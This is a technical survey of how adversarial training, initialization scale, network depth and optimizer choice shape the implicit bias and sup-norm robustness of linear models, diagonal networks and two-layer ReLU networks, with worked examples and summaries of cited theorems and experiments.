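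When ρ exceeds ρ*, no classifier withstands all the perturbations. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the adversarial training loss then has a finite minimizer, which also minimizes the ordinary training loss plus an explicit norm penalty. In the running example, x = (3, 1, …, 1) in ten dimensions, ρ* is 3, and for any larger ρ the minimizer is w = 0. From here on, we assume ρ is below ρ*.

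Once L_ρ falls below 1, every term in the sum is below 1, so y⟨w,x⟩ exceeds ρ‖w‖₁ on every training point and the sup-norm margin exceeds ρ. This holds for any parameterization of w. A diagonal network trained by gradient flow from equal starting values always reaches L_ρ < 1, because L_ρ is convex in w and the mirror-flow convergence argument requires only convexity. Depth and α therefore affect only where the margin ends up between ρ and ρ*.

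Adversarial training can keep a deep network from ending at a bad solution. With the training points (4, 1) and (1, 3), a depth-3 network with a small α ends at the classifier (1, 0) under standard training. This classifier has margin 1, although the best margin is 2.2. With perturbations of size ρ = 1.5, the network cannot end there, because increasing the first weight too far raises the adversarial loss on the second point. The first weight stops growing at about 0.54, which gives the second weight time to grow. At ρ = 0.5, the perturbations are too small to prevent the bad solution.

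### Why plain gradient descent keeps an L2 preference

Let ℓ be the adversarial loss on a single point. The negative gradient of L_ρ with respect to w is

Σ ℓ · (yx − ρ sign(w)).

Each bracket is a training point after its worst perturbation, multiplied by its label. As in ordinary training, the points closest to the decision boundary come to dominate, and w becomes a non-negative combination of them. With perturbed points, this gives the solution of

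minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to y⟨w,x⟩ − ρ‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 on every training point.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small steps converges to this classifier. If each training point is surrounded by a box of half-width ρ, the classifier's boundary maximizes the Euclidean distance to the nearest box. The perturbations determine which classifiers are admissible, but gradient descent still converges to the one with the smallest L2 norm.

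Li and colleagues also rewrote the problem so that the constraint no longer contains ρ. The same classifier minimizes

‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ subject to y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1

for some λ that depends on ρ and the data. To find λ, let m(w) be the smallest y⟨w,x⟩ over the training points, and let γ be the largest value of (m(w) − ρ‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂ over all w. Every classifier then satisfies

m(w) ≤ γ‖w‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₁,

with equality only for the solution, up to scale. Among classifiers scaled to m(w) = 1, the solution therefore has the smallest ‖w‖₂ + (ρ/γ)‖w‖₁, so λ = ρ/γ. At ρ = 0 this is zero, which gives the L2 solution. As ρ rises, γ falls, and it reaches zero at ρ*, so λ grows without bound and the L1 norm takes over.

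The formula also limits how much the L2 preference can cost. The solution's sup-norm margin is ρ + γ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. Since γ is at least ρ* − ρ, and the ratio of the norms is at least 1/√d, the margin is at least

ρ + (ρ* − ρ)/√d.

In 512 dimensions, ordinary training of a linear model guarantees only about 4% of the best margin. Adversarial training with radius ρ = ρ*/4 guarantees about 28%, nearly all of which comes from requiring the margin to exceed ρ.

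*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) derives an explicit solution for one training point. Each weight has the sign of x_i and is proportional to |x_i| − ρ, or is zero if |x_i| is below ρ. In the running example, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 changes the ratio of the large weight to each small one from 3 : 1 to 5 : 1 and raises the sup-norm margin from 1.5 to 1.71. Once ρ reaches 1, a third of its maximum, the nine small weights are zero and the plain linear model has reached the L1 solution.

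Li and colleagues tested sup-norm adversarial training on four points in the plane, for 500,000 steps at ρ = 0.5. The classifier converged as predicted. However, the L2, L1 and robust L2 solutions are all (0, 1) on these data, so the experiment couldn't show how the perturbations change the classifier's direction.

### Why all methods agree at the largest radius

The choice of method matters less as ρ approaches ρ*. A classifier that withstands perturbations of radius ρ* must have a sup-norm margin of at least ρ*. Since ρ* is the largest margin any classifier can have, such a classifier must be an L1 solution. Tsilivis and colleagues proved the corresponding statement for any perturbation norm and any norm that the training method is biased toward. At the largest feasible radius, every classifier that separates the perturbed points is optimal for every method.

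At ρ*, the nearest perturbed points lie on the boundary, so the adversarial loss cannot go to zero. The result applies in the limit as ρ approaches ρ* from below. If the data have several L1 solutions, different methods may still find different ones, with the same margin on the training points.

### The depth-2 network replaces L2 with L1

For a diagonal network, the relevant distance for gradient descent is in the parameters u₊ and u₋ rather than in w. Tsilivis and colleagues started from a theorem about homogeneous networks in Lyu and Zhu's *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. In these networks, multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Under the theorem, if this rescaling does not change the worst perturbation and the adversarial loss goes to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a stationary point of a constrained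 problem. The problem is to minimize the parameters' squared L2 norm while classifying every perturbed point with a score of at least 1.

The depth-2 diagonal network meets both structural conditions. Multiplying its parameters by c multiplies the output by c², and the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of w, which stay the same. The problem is therefore to minimize

½(‖u₊‖² + ‖u₋‖²) subject to y⟨w,x⟩ − ρ‖w‖₁ ≥ 1, with w = u₊² − u₋².

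As in ordinary training, the smallest objective value among parameters that produce a given w is ½‖w‖₁. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore concluded that the problem amounts to minimizing ‖w‖₁ under the same constraint.

For the network, L1 thus replaces the linear model's L2 in the mixed penalty, giving ‖w‖₁ + λ‖w‖₁, which has the same minimizer as ‖w‖₁ for any λ. Adversarial training therefore targets the ordinary L1 solution at every feasible ρ and can only change how the network reaches that solution.

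Adversarial training may reach the same direction sooner than ordinary training. Li and colleagues found such a speedup for a linear model under L2 perturbations, where the target direction also stays the same. If the perturbation radius is set just below its maximum, by a margin that depends on the planned number of steps T, the error in direction shrinks roughly like 1/√T, compared with 1/log T in ordinary training.

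There is no such theorem for the diagonal network, but larger weights should have a similar effect, because a network leaves the kernel regime when its weights become large compared with α². Near the L1 solution, an adversarial loss of ε requires an L1 norm of about log(1/ε)/(ρ* − ρ). At ρ = 0.9ρ*, this is ten times the norm that ordinary training needs for the same loss.

### One training point at different radii

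The running example shows how ρ, α and depth combine. The mirror-flow formulas still hold, with x_i − ρ in place of x_i, or zero for coordinates below ρ. At depth 2 this gives

w_i = 2α² sinh(s · max(x_i − ρ, 0)).

The table gives the sup-norm margin when the adversarial loss reaches 10^-8. The column ρ = 0 is ordinary training.

| Model | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ from 1 up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
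| Linear | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 3 |
| Depth 2, α = 1 | 1.60 | 1.95 | 2.65 | 3 |
| Depth 3, α = 1 | 1.69 | 2.10 | 2.73 | 3 |
| Depth 2, α = 0.1 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3 |

At α = 1, ordinary training of the depth-2 network reaches a margin of 1.97 only at a loss near 10^-35. Adversarial training with perturbations of radius 0.5 reaches a margin of 1.95 at an ordinary loss of about 10^-11. Most of the gain comes because the perturbations keep the small coordinates small, and the larger weights contribute only a little.

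In this example, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 without perturbations gives a larger margin than training with moderate perturbations (ρ = 0.9) at α = 1. As ρ grows, the values in the rows converge, and from ρ = 1 on neither α nor depth makes a difference. With several training points, the values would normally converge only as ρ approaches ρ*, because a coordinate that is small in one point may be large in another.

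Perturbations also keep the weights near w = 0 for longer at the start of training. While the weights are tiny, the first weight of a depth-2 network grows at a rate proportional to 3 − ρ, so at ρ = 2 this phase lasts three times as long as in ordinary training.

### What a stationary point leaves open

Lyu and Zhu's theorem guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, which need not be the L1 solution because the parameter problem is not convex. Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that one could prove convergence to the L1 solution by extending the methods of Moroshko and colleagues.

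Vardi and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training of a depth-2 network fails to maximize the sup-norm margin. The network's two layers multiply entrywise to give w. The only training point is (1, 2), and both layers start at (1, 0). Both parameters for the second coordinate are zero, so they receive no gradient and stay at zero. The network ends at (1, 0), with a sup-norm margin of 1, although using the second coordinate alone would give 2. With other data, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

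Adversarial training at a radius below 1 would end at the same point. At a radius between 1 and 2, the first weight would shrink towards zero and the adversarial loss would never fall below 1, so the theorem's assumption would not hold.

A network whose parameters all start at the same positive α avoids this failure, but stationarity alone does not rule out other poor sparse classifiers. The 2024 mirror-flow theorem of Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion rules them out for ordinary training. It does not apply directly to adversarial training, because the term ρ‖w‖₁ inside the exponent is not differentiable wherever a weight is zero. An extension looks plausible, since the loss remains convex in w.

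Even without a proof, the harm from poor stationary points is limited. In the running example, the classifier that uses only the second coordinate is stationary in ordinary training, but its margin is 1, so it violates the constraint at any radius ρ above 1. A larger radius rules out more poor stationary points, and the rest have margins above ρ.

Lyu and Zhu's theorem also covers diagonal networks of depth D > 2, but the target changes because the squared parameter norm then corresponds to the L(2/D) quasi-norm. The limit is a stationary point of the problem of minimizing this quasi-norm under the robust constraint, and it may depend on α. The 2026 theorem of Zhao and colleagues describes the solutions of deeper networks much more precisely, but for ordinary regression with vanishing initialization.

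### Simulations with sparse and dense data

On synthetic data in 512 dimensions, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent on w, coordinate descent on w, and gradient descent on a depth-2 diagonal network. Coordinate descent is a useful reference because, like the diagonal network, it favours a small L1 norm. They proved that the continuous-time version of coordinate descent reaches the classifier with the smallest L1 norm among those that withstand the perturbations.

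A true linear classifier w* labelled the inputs. Dense vectors had 512 nonzero entries, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Sparse vectors had entries of −1, 0 or +1, with four nonzero entries on average. (The appendix's descriptions of some sparse cases do not match their labels, so the sparsity levels here come from the main text.) The training sets had between 64 and 1,024 points.

For each training set, 100,000 steps of coordinate descent without perturbations gave an estimate of ρ*. All three models were then trained at fractions of this value, including a quarter and a half. The experiments measured the generalization gap, which is the accuracy on the training set minus the accuracy on 262,144 new inputs, both under perturbation. Almost every run classified all perturbed training points correctly, so the gap is essentially the robust test error. The exceptions were runs on the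 largest training sets with sparse data, where the margin was so small that training accuracy only approached 100%.

| Data | Training without perturbations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense w*, dense inputs | All three methods similar | Gradient descent on w worse, by more than 20 percentage points with few training points |
| Sparse w*, dense inputs | Gradient descent on w already worse | Its disadvantage is larger at a quarter of ρ* |
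| Dense w*, sparse inputs | Gradient descent on w better | It can remain better |

The generalization bounds predicted the result in the third row, but not the size of the difference in the first. In the first two rows, the diagonal network and coordinate descent both did better than gradient descent on w. These two methods have little in common apart from a bias toward a small L1 norm, so that bias is the most likely explanation.

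Averaged over training set sizes, the advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent on w grew as ρ rose from zero to a quarter of ρ*. The advantage shrank at larger radii, as the theory of the largest radius predicts. On dense data at half of ρ*, coordinate descent had lower robust error but higher error on unperturbed inputs, so choosing the method that suits the perturbations can reduce ordinary accuracy.

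Tsilivis and colleagues tested each model only at the radius used in its training, so the runs without perturbations do not measure robustness. The two columns of the table differ in both training and test. An ordinarily trained diagonal network could have been far more robust than an ordinarily trained linear model, and testing the same models at a positive ρ would have settled this with almost no extra computation.

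The radius also varied within each curve, because ρ* depends on the training set and tends to shrink as the set grows. A curve that falls with more data therefore partly reflects a weaker attack. The comparison between the three methods is still fair, because all three were tested at the same ρ for each training set size.

### The settings of the diagonal network

The diagonal network always had depth 2 and the same initialization scale. Tsilivis and colleagues report a scale of 0.001, but they divide it by the square root of the number of parameters (1,024), so each parameter started at about 0.00003, which is α in the notation used here. They chose this scale so that the preference for a small L1 norm would appear quickly.

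The diagonal network used a constant learning rate of 0.002. The two linear methods started from w = 0 and used a learning rate that grew as the loss fell, up to 100,000. All three stopped at a training loss of 0.001 or after 200,000 steps.

At this α and loss, the ratio μ = α²/log(1/ε) is about 10^-10, so the network was far outside the kernel regime. The simulations compare only this extreme setting with a plain linear model, so they don't show how robustness changes with α or depth, or whether a larger α would have done as well. At a loss of 0.001, such a small α may even have caused a few features learned early to dominate. Adversarial training limits this harm by keeping the margin above ρ, but ρ was only a quarter of ρ*, so the margin could still be well below ρ*.

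### Large steps

The results on the limit direction were proved for small steps or gradient flow. Li and colleagues needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension, which nobody would use in practice. In November 2026, Feng and Paudice removed this restriction for the linear model with the logistic loss. For any constant step size and any ρ below ρ*, gradient descent on w converges to the same robust L2 direction. After t steps, the error in the direction is at most of order

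(ln ln t)/(ln t).

The earlier bound was of order 1/√(ln t). Feng and Paudice also proved that the new rate is the best possible. Their proof uses the points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with ρ = 1/4. On these points, ordinary training converges to the direction (2, 1), with a sup-norm margin of 0.42. Adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which is also the L1 solution, with a margin of 0.5.

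The ratio of the second weight to the first converges slowly because the second weight keeps growing. The worst perturbation makes the first point's second coordinate zero, so only the second point increases this weight, and it does so more slowly as the weight grows. The first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so their ratio goes to zero, but by this estimate it is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

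The loss converges less reliably than in ordinary training. For any ρ below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice constructed a single training point on which the adversarial loss after T steps stays above a positive constant, whatever the step size. The point has one coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny ones. The tiny coordinates are smaller than ρ, so their weights should be zero, but each step overshoots and the weights keep changing sign. Each of these weights is small, but together they add enough to ‖w‖₁ to keep the loss high. The construction needs 1.6 billion dimensions for T = 100, so it rules out a uniform guarantee but doesn't describe typical data.

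Neither theorem covers diagonal networks. The convergence proof relies on the loss being convex in the trained parameters, which is true for w but not for u₊ and u₋. It therefore remains open whether a depth-2 network trained adversarially with large steps still reaches the L1 solution.

The overshooting should be much weaker in a diagonal network with a small α. Near zero, a depth-2 weight moves about 8α² times as far per step as a weight in a linear model. For the α that Tsilivis and colleagues use, this factor is below 10^-8.

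Large steps could also make the network sparser. In ordinary training, every step with a nonzero gradient shrinks a coordinate's effective α, which raises the penalty on using that coordinate. Under adversarial training, the gradient on an unused coordinate keeps changing sign as its weight crosses zero, so the coordinate's effective α would shrink while its weight stays near zero. If strong enough, this effect would concentrate the penalty on unused features and bring the network closer to the L1 solution. Nobody appears to have tested this. A test would also need to vary α, to separate the effect of the steps from that of the initialization.

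## Evidence from nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks also have a kernel regime and a rich regime. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling down a finite network's output pushes it towards the rich regime, and scaling it up makes training nearly linear, or "lazy". In the diagonal network, the rich regime favours a small L1 norm of the weights on the input coordinates, and that norm determines sup-norm robustness exactly. Neither fact carries over unchanged to nonlinear networks, so the rich regime may not make them more robust.

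### Input gradients in place of weights

Most of the networks below have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, so the output is

f(x) = Σ a_j max(⟨w_j, x⟩, 0).

While the same neurons stay active, f is a linear function whose weights are the input gradient ∇f(x), the sum of a_j w_j over the active neurons. A sup-norm perturbation of radius ρ that doesn't change which neurons are active therefore changes the output by at most ρ‖∇f(x)‖₁. This bound has the same form as in the linear case, but the gradient varies with the input, and a larger perturbation can switch neurons on or off. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even for a model that is linear in fixed nonlinear features, it is unclear how to compute the right margin without further assumptions about the features.

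A weaker statement holds for perturbations of any size. The output changes by at most

ρ Σ |a_j|‖w_j‖₁.

This sum can be large even when few neurons are active, because a single neuron can have nonzero weights on every input. For images with 784 pixels, a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if only one weight is nonzero and 28 if all the weights have equal magnitude.

There is also reason to doubt that gradient descent favours neurons that depend on few inputs. Suppose a fully connected network starts from Gaussian first-layer weights. If we rotate all inputs and first-layer weights together, no output changes, and the rotated weights are as likely a starting point as the original ones. Gradient descent then follows the rotated path and learns the same function in rotated coordinates. It therefore has no bias toward the coordinate axes at any initialization scale, whereas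 sup-norm robustness depends on the choice of axes. The diagonal network does have such a bias because it gives each coordinate its own parameters.

### Sparse in neurons, dense in inputs

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied data on which a small initialization produces a network with very few distinct neurons and poor robustness. The inputs form K tight clusters whose centres are orthogonal unit vectors. Some clusters are labelled positive and the rest negative, but the labels don't identify an input's cluster.

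The ordinary ReLU was compared with pReLU, a modified version that raises the neuron's output to the power p and divides it by ‖w_j‖^(p−1), where w_j is the neuron's weight vector. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between the input and w_j, raised to the power p − 1. The neuron therefore responds strongly only to inputs close to the direction of w_j.

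While the weights are tiny, each neuron mainly changes direction. It turns towards a sum of the training points that activate it, each weighted in proportion to that same power of the cosine. At p = 1 all these points count equally, which draws positive neurons towards the average of the positive clusters. At p = 3 or more, the nearest points dominate and the neuron settles on a single cluster. Min and Vidal proved this tendency for a training set consisting of the K centres. The final outcome of training was still a conjecture in 2024.

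One experiment used ten clusters, six of them in the positive class, in 1,000 dimensions. The networks had 2,000 neurons, and the initial weights had a standard deviation of 10^-7. After training, the large neurons of the ReLU network pointed in only two directions, those of the two class averages. The network with p = 3 learned all ten cluster centres and was much more robust to L2 attacks than the ReLU network.

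Their theorems also concern L2 perturbations. The ReLU solution fails at a radius of about 1/√K, while the pReLU solution withstands perturbations of radius up to about 0.71 for any K. The sup-norm radii are also easy to work out if the centres lie along coordinate axes and the clusters have no spread. The table gives the largest radius that each network withstands on all ten centres.

| Network | L2 radius | Sup-norm radius |
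|---|---|---|
| Two ReLU neurons, one for each class | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Ten ReLU neurons, one for each cluster | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Ten pReLU neurons with p = 3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The two-neuron network is the sparsest in neurons and the least robust. Each of its neurons depends on all the coordinates of one class, so an attacker can shift ten coordinates slightly and add up the effects. In the second network, each neuron depends on one coordinate, and the output of a neuron that is already off can't be pushed lower. Gradient flow still favours the two-neuron network. In a two-layer ReLU network, a small squared parameter norm amounts to a small Σ|a_j|‖w_j‖₂, which is about 4.4 for the two-neuron network and 10 for the one with ten ReLU neurons.

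The first row is also the best any linear classifier can do. A linear classifier needs a weight of size at least 1 on each of ten coordinates to give all ten centres a score of at least 1, so its L1 norm is at least 10 and its sup-norm margin is at most 0.1. The L1 and L2 solutions are identical, so α and depth would make no difference to a diagonal network trained on these centres, and the difference here comes from the activation function.

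A larger initialization would not make the ReLU network robust either. Min and Vidal cite a 2023 result by Frei and colleagues, who proved that on very similar data, gradient flow leads ReLU networks to solutions that fail at a radius of order 1/√K, whatever the initialization.

Min and Vidal also ran sup-norm attacks on 500-neuron networks trained to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST. Robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly higher with p above 1 than with the ordinary ReLU. These networks used the Adam optimizer and started from a standard initialization rather than a small one, so the experiment tests the activation function but not small initialization. The neurons did not learn individual digits, and Min and Vidal suggest that the gain came from more varied hidden features.

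### Networks that stay close to their initialization

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest theoretical case against the lazy regime. It studies two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons and unit-length inputs in d dimensions. The first-layer weights start as standard Gaussian vectors, the output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and the sum over neurons is divided by √m. A network counts as lazy if every neuron's weight vector stays within a constant times 1/√m of its initial value.

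For any given input, they proved that with high probability one gradient step on the input flips the prediction of every such network. The step has an L2 length of order 1/√d. Three estimates explain why:

- the output has constant size;
- the input gradient has length of order √d, inherited from the random initial weights;
- the gradient hardly changes over so short a step.

The width must lie between about d^2.4 and an exponential of d^0.24. The result doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further. Rescaling all the first-layer weights by the same factor doesn't help either, because it doesn't change any prediction.

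This result is for the L2 norm, but no coordinate of a perturbation can exceed the perturbation's L2 norm, so these networks also fail at a sup-norm radius of order 1/√d. If the gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates, its L1 norm is of order d, and a sup-norm radius of order 1/d is enough to make them fail. That is much smaller than a typical input coordinate, which is about 1/√d.

Wang and colleagues first trained networks on MNIST zeros and ones in the ordinary way, stopping as soon as any neuron's weights had moved a set distance from their initial values. All of these networks had a test error below 1%. The ones that had moved further needed larger perturbations to change their predictions, but they had also trained for longer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distance from that of training time.

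A second experiment used adversarial training and projected the weights back into the allowed region after each step. At full resolution (784 pixels) and a perturbation of L2 length 0.2, the networks withstood the attack almost completely once the allowed distance slightly exceeded a threshold of 25/√m. Below this threshold, robust accuracy quickly fell to zero. For m = 1,000 the threshold is 0.79, less than 3% of a neuron's initial length of about 28, so a small relative movement was enough for adversarial training to succeed. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce robust networks if the weights could move this far.

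Dohmatob and Bietti reached a less favourable conclusion about training outside the lazy regime, partly because they measured robustness differently. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and their targets are quadratic functions xᵀBx plus a constant, where the matrix B has no negative eigenvalues. They measured sensitivity by the average squared L2 length of the network's input gradient, divided by the same average for the target. A smaller value means a more stable network, and a network that outputs a constant scores zero.

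A fully trained network with quadratic activations learns the best approximation of B that its number of neurons allows. If it captures 70% of the sum of B's squared eigenvalues, its sensitivity is 0.7 and its normalized test error is 0.3. Sensitivity and error add up to 1 in the limit of large width and dimension, so the network can be more stable than the target only by learning less of it.

The same formulas allow a comparison with the lazy regime. Suppose B has equal eigenvalues in a tenth of all directions and zeros elsewhere, and the network has one neuron for every ten inputs. Full training learns the target exactly, with sensitivity 1. A linearized network, excluding its initial random function, learns very little, with a test error of 0.82. Its sensitivity is only 0.06, so by this measure it is much more stable than the fully trained network.

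Dohmatob and Bietti's warning about badly scaled initialization comes from adding the initial random function back in. They concluded that this function leaves the test error unchanged but adds the sensitivity of the untrained network, and they reported a close match in simulations with 450 inputs, 10 to 1,500 neurons and a million samples. But it is hard to see how both conclusions can hold at every width. When the network has at least as many neurons as inputs, the formula gives zero test error, so the network computes the target and must be exactly as sensitive as the target. With quadratic activations, the linearized network can also cancel its initial function, and a fit to unlimited data should do so. The harm is easier to explain when data are limited, because training may then leave part of the initial function in place, as it does for inputs confined to a subspace.

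*Robustness in deep learning* (2022) gives initialization a smaller role. It derives upper bounds on the average effect of perturbations for two-layer networks outside the lazy regime. Greater width improves robustness under each initialization considered, and the initialization affects how fast robustness improves with width.

None of this work varied only the initialization scale of a nonlinear network and measured its sup-norm robustness, and no newer experiment appears to have done so.

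### Changing the training geometry

The choice of optimizer can also introduce a preference for coordinates. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent. They trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks without intercepts to distinguish MNIST 2s from 7s, using random subsets of the training images. Without perturbations, the two methods reached similar test accuracy.

With adversarial training at a sup-norm radius of 0.2, sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, averaged over three random seeds. Both methods classified every perturbed training image correctly, so their accuracy differed only on new images. Gradient descent's robust test accuracy also fell late in training, a pattern called robust overfitting, while sign descent's did not.

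The linear theory predicts the opposite order, because in a linear model sign descent keeps the largest weight small rather than the L1 norm of the weights. In the ReLU network, sign descent limits the largest parameter in both layers, and nobody has worked out how this affects the L1 norm of the input gradient.

In convolutional networks with intercepts, trained on all ten digits, the order reversed, and gradient descent gave higher robust accuracy than sign descent. The gap widened as the training sets shrank and the perturbation radius grew. The choice of optimizer therefore affects robustness in these networks, but neither method is better in general. Tsilivis and colleagues did not test coordinate descent on images, although it favours a small L1 norm in linear models. They had found it easier to train networks with sign descent than with the other alternatives to gradient descent.

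Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) included coordinate descent in *Flavors of Margin* and varied the initialization scale. They used Gaussian inputs labeled by a small, sparse ReLU network, and trained wider networks to reproduce the labels. They measured margins relative to the size of the parameters instead of attacking the inputs. One of these margins, the L1 parameter margin, is the smallest y f(x) on the training set divided by the squared L1 norm of all parameters.

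This margin does say something about sup-norm robustness. For each neuron,

|a_j| + ‖w_j‖₁ ≥ 2√(|a_j|‖w_j‖₁),

so the sum Σ|a_j|‖w_j‖₁ is at most a quarter of the squared L1 norm of all parameters. Since this sum limits how far a perturbation can move the output, no sup-norm perturbation smaller than four times the L1 parameter margin can change a prediction on the training set.

Smaller initialization led to larger parameter margins at the end of training, especially for coordinate descent and the L1 parameter margin. In that experiment, it therefore raised a guaranteed level of sup-norm robustness in a nonlinear network. The guarantee covers only the training points and may be far below the true radius.

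Larger parameter margins did not reliably improve accuracy on new, unperturbed inputs. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent after the network had fitted all training points improved test accuracy only marginally. Networks trained with coordinate descent from the start did much better, which suggests that the early phase of training mattered more than the final margin.

In May 2026, Jacobs and Montúfar brought the hyperbolic entropy to nonlinear networks. They trained with mirror descent, so each parameter moved in the way an effective weight moves in a depth-2 diagonal network. For homogeneous networks, they proved that the direction of the parameters approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the L1 norm of all parameters while fitting the data. For two layers, this amounts to minimizing

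Σ √(|a_j|‖w_j‖₁).

The square root favours few active neurons, much as the L(2/D) quasi-norm favours few weights in a diagonal network of depth 4. Unlike gradient descent, the L1 norm inside it also favours neurons that depend on few inputs. But on the ten clusters with axis-aligned centres, this penalty is again about 4.4 for the network with two neurons and 10 for the more robust one with ten ReLU neurons. The penalty therefore favours the less robust network there, because its preference for few neurons outweighs its preference for few inputs.

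They trained networks with 100 hidden neurons to reproduce labels generated by a network with three neurons. Hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weight on a few neurons aligned with the original three, whereas gradient descent left many small weights. They also trained VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 colour images, starting in the lazy regime. Hyperbolic entropy reached the best validation accuracy of the methods they compared, and the network lost less accuracy when they removed its smallest weights.

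These experiments measured accuracy, weight distributions and the effect of removing weights, but not robustness to perturbations. Sparse first-layer weights could lower sup-norm sensitivity, but the later layers of a deep network can amplify a small change, so the weight distribution alone isn't enough to tell whether the network is robust.

The slow convergence found in diagonal networks can become worse with depth. Jacobs and Montúfar's time estimate for the diagonal network, exp(2α²d), is the case L = 1 of

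exp((√λ · n)^L),

where n is the number of parameters, the output scales as their L-th power, and λ is the setting of the hyperbolic entropy that corresponds to 4α⁴. If √λ·n is 10, the exponent is 100 for two layers and 1,000 for three. Their recommended setting, λ = 1/n², makes the exponent 1 at any depth. On CIFAR-10, too, only small values of λ changed the distribution of the weights.

### The time needed to reach a robust solution

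Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow with pReLU finds robust solutions on clustered data, but their theorem does not give the number of steps ordinary gradient descent would need. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, worked out that number for a network small enough to solve almost completely. The network has two ReLU neurons with intercepts, one adding to the output and one subtracting from it, and it learns to separate the points −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, where both points have a margin of 1. Because the input has only one coordinate, the sup norm and the L2 norm are the same.

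Once both points are on the correct side, each neuron eventually responds to only one of them. The boundary then lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ their intercepts. The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting values, while the denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps t. The margin therefore falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/ln t for almost every starting point. Smorodinsky and colleagues describe this as the first explicit lower bound on the convergence of a robustness margin in a nonlinear model.

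The intercepts start at zero, as is standard, so the boundary starts at exactly 0. Training first moves it away, because the two neurons grow at different speeds, and then brings it back very slowly. Of 10,000 simulated runs from a standard random initialization, 2,368 learned to classify both points. In about a tenth of these successful runs, the constant in the numerator is at least 1 in magnitude. For those runs, bringing the margin to within 0.01 of its best value requires a denominator of at least 100. Reaching that denominator would take roughly 10^44 steps at the simulations' step size of 0.05.

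In the same equations, if the intercepts start at zero, the constant is half the sum of the two starting weights, which have opposite signs. Dividing both weights by ten therefore divides the constant by ten. A run with a constant of 1 then needs a denominator of only 10, which it reaches after about 400,000 steps. Here a smaller initialization makes a nonlinear network more robust at practical training times because it reduces an initial imbalance between two neurons, not because of sparsity.

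Longer training doesn't always improve robustness. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives robustness guarantees that depend on the initial weights and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), first for graph neural networks and then for a general family of networks. The paper concludes that more epochs can improve accuracy on clean data while reducing adversarial robustness, the opposite of what happens in the two-neuron network after its early phase. The two results don't contradict each other, because a guarantee can weaken while the network itself becomes more robust. Comparing them would require training the same network from several initialization scales and attacking it at several points during training.
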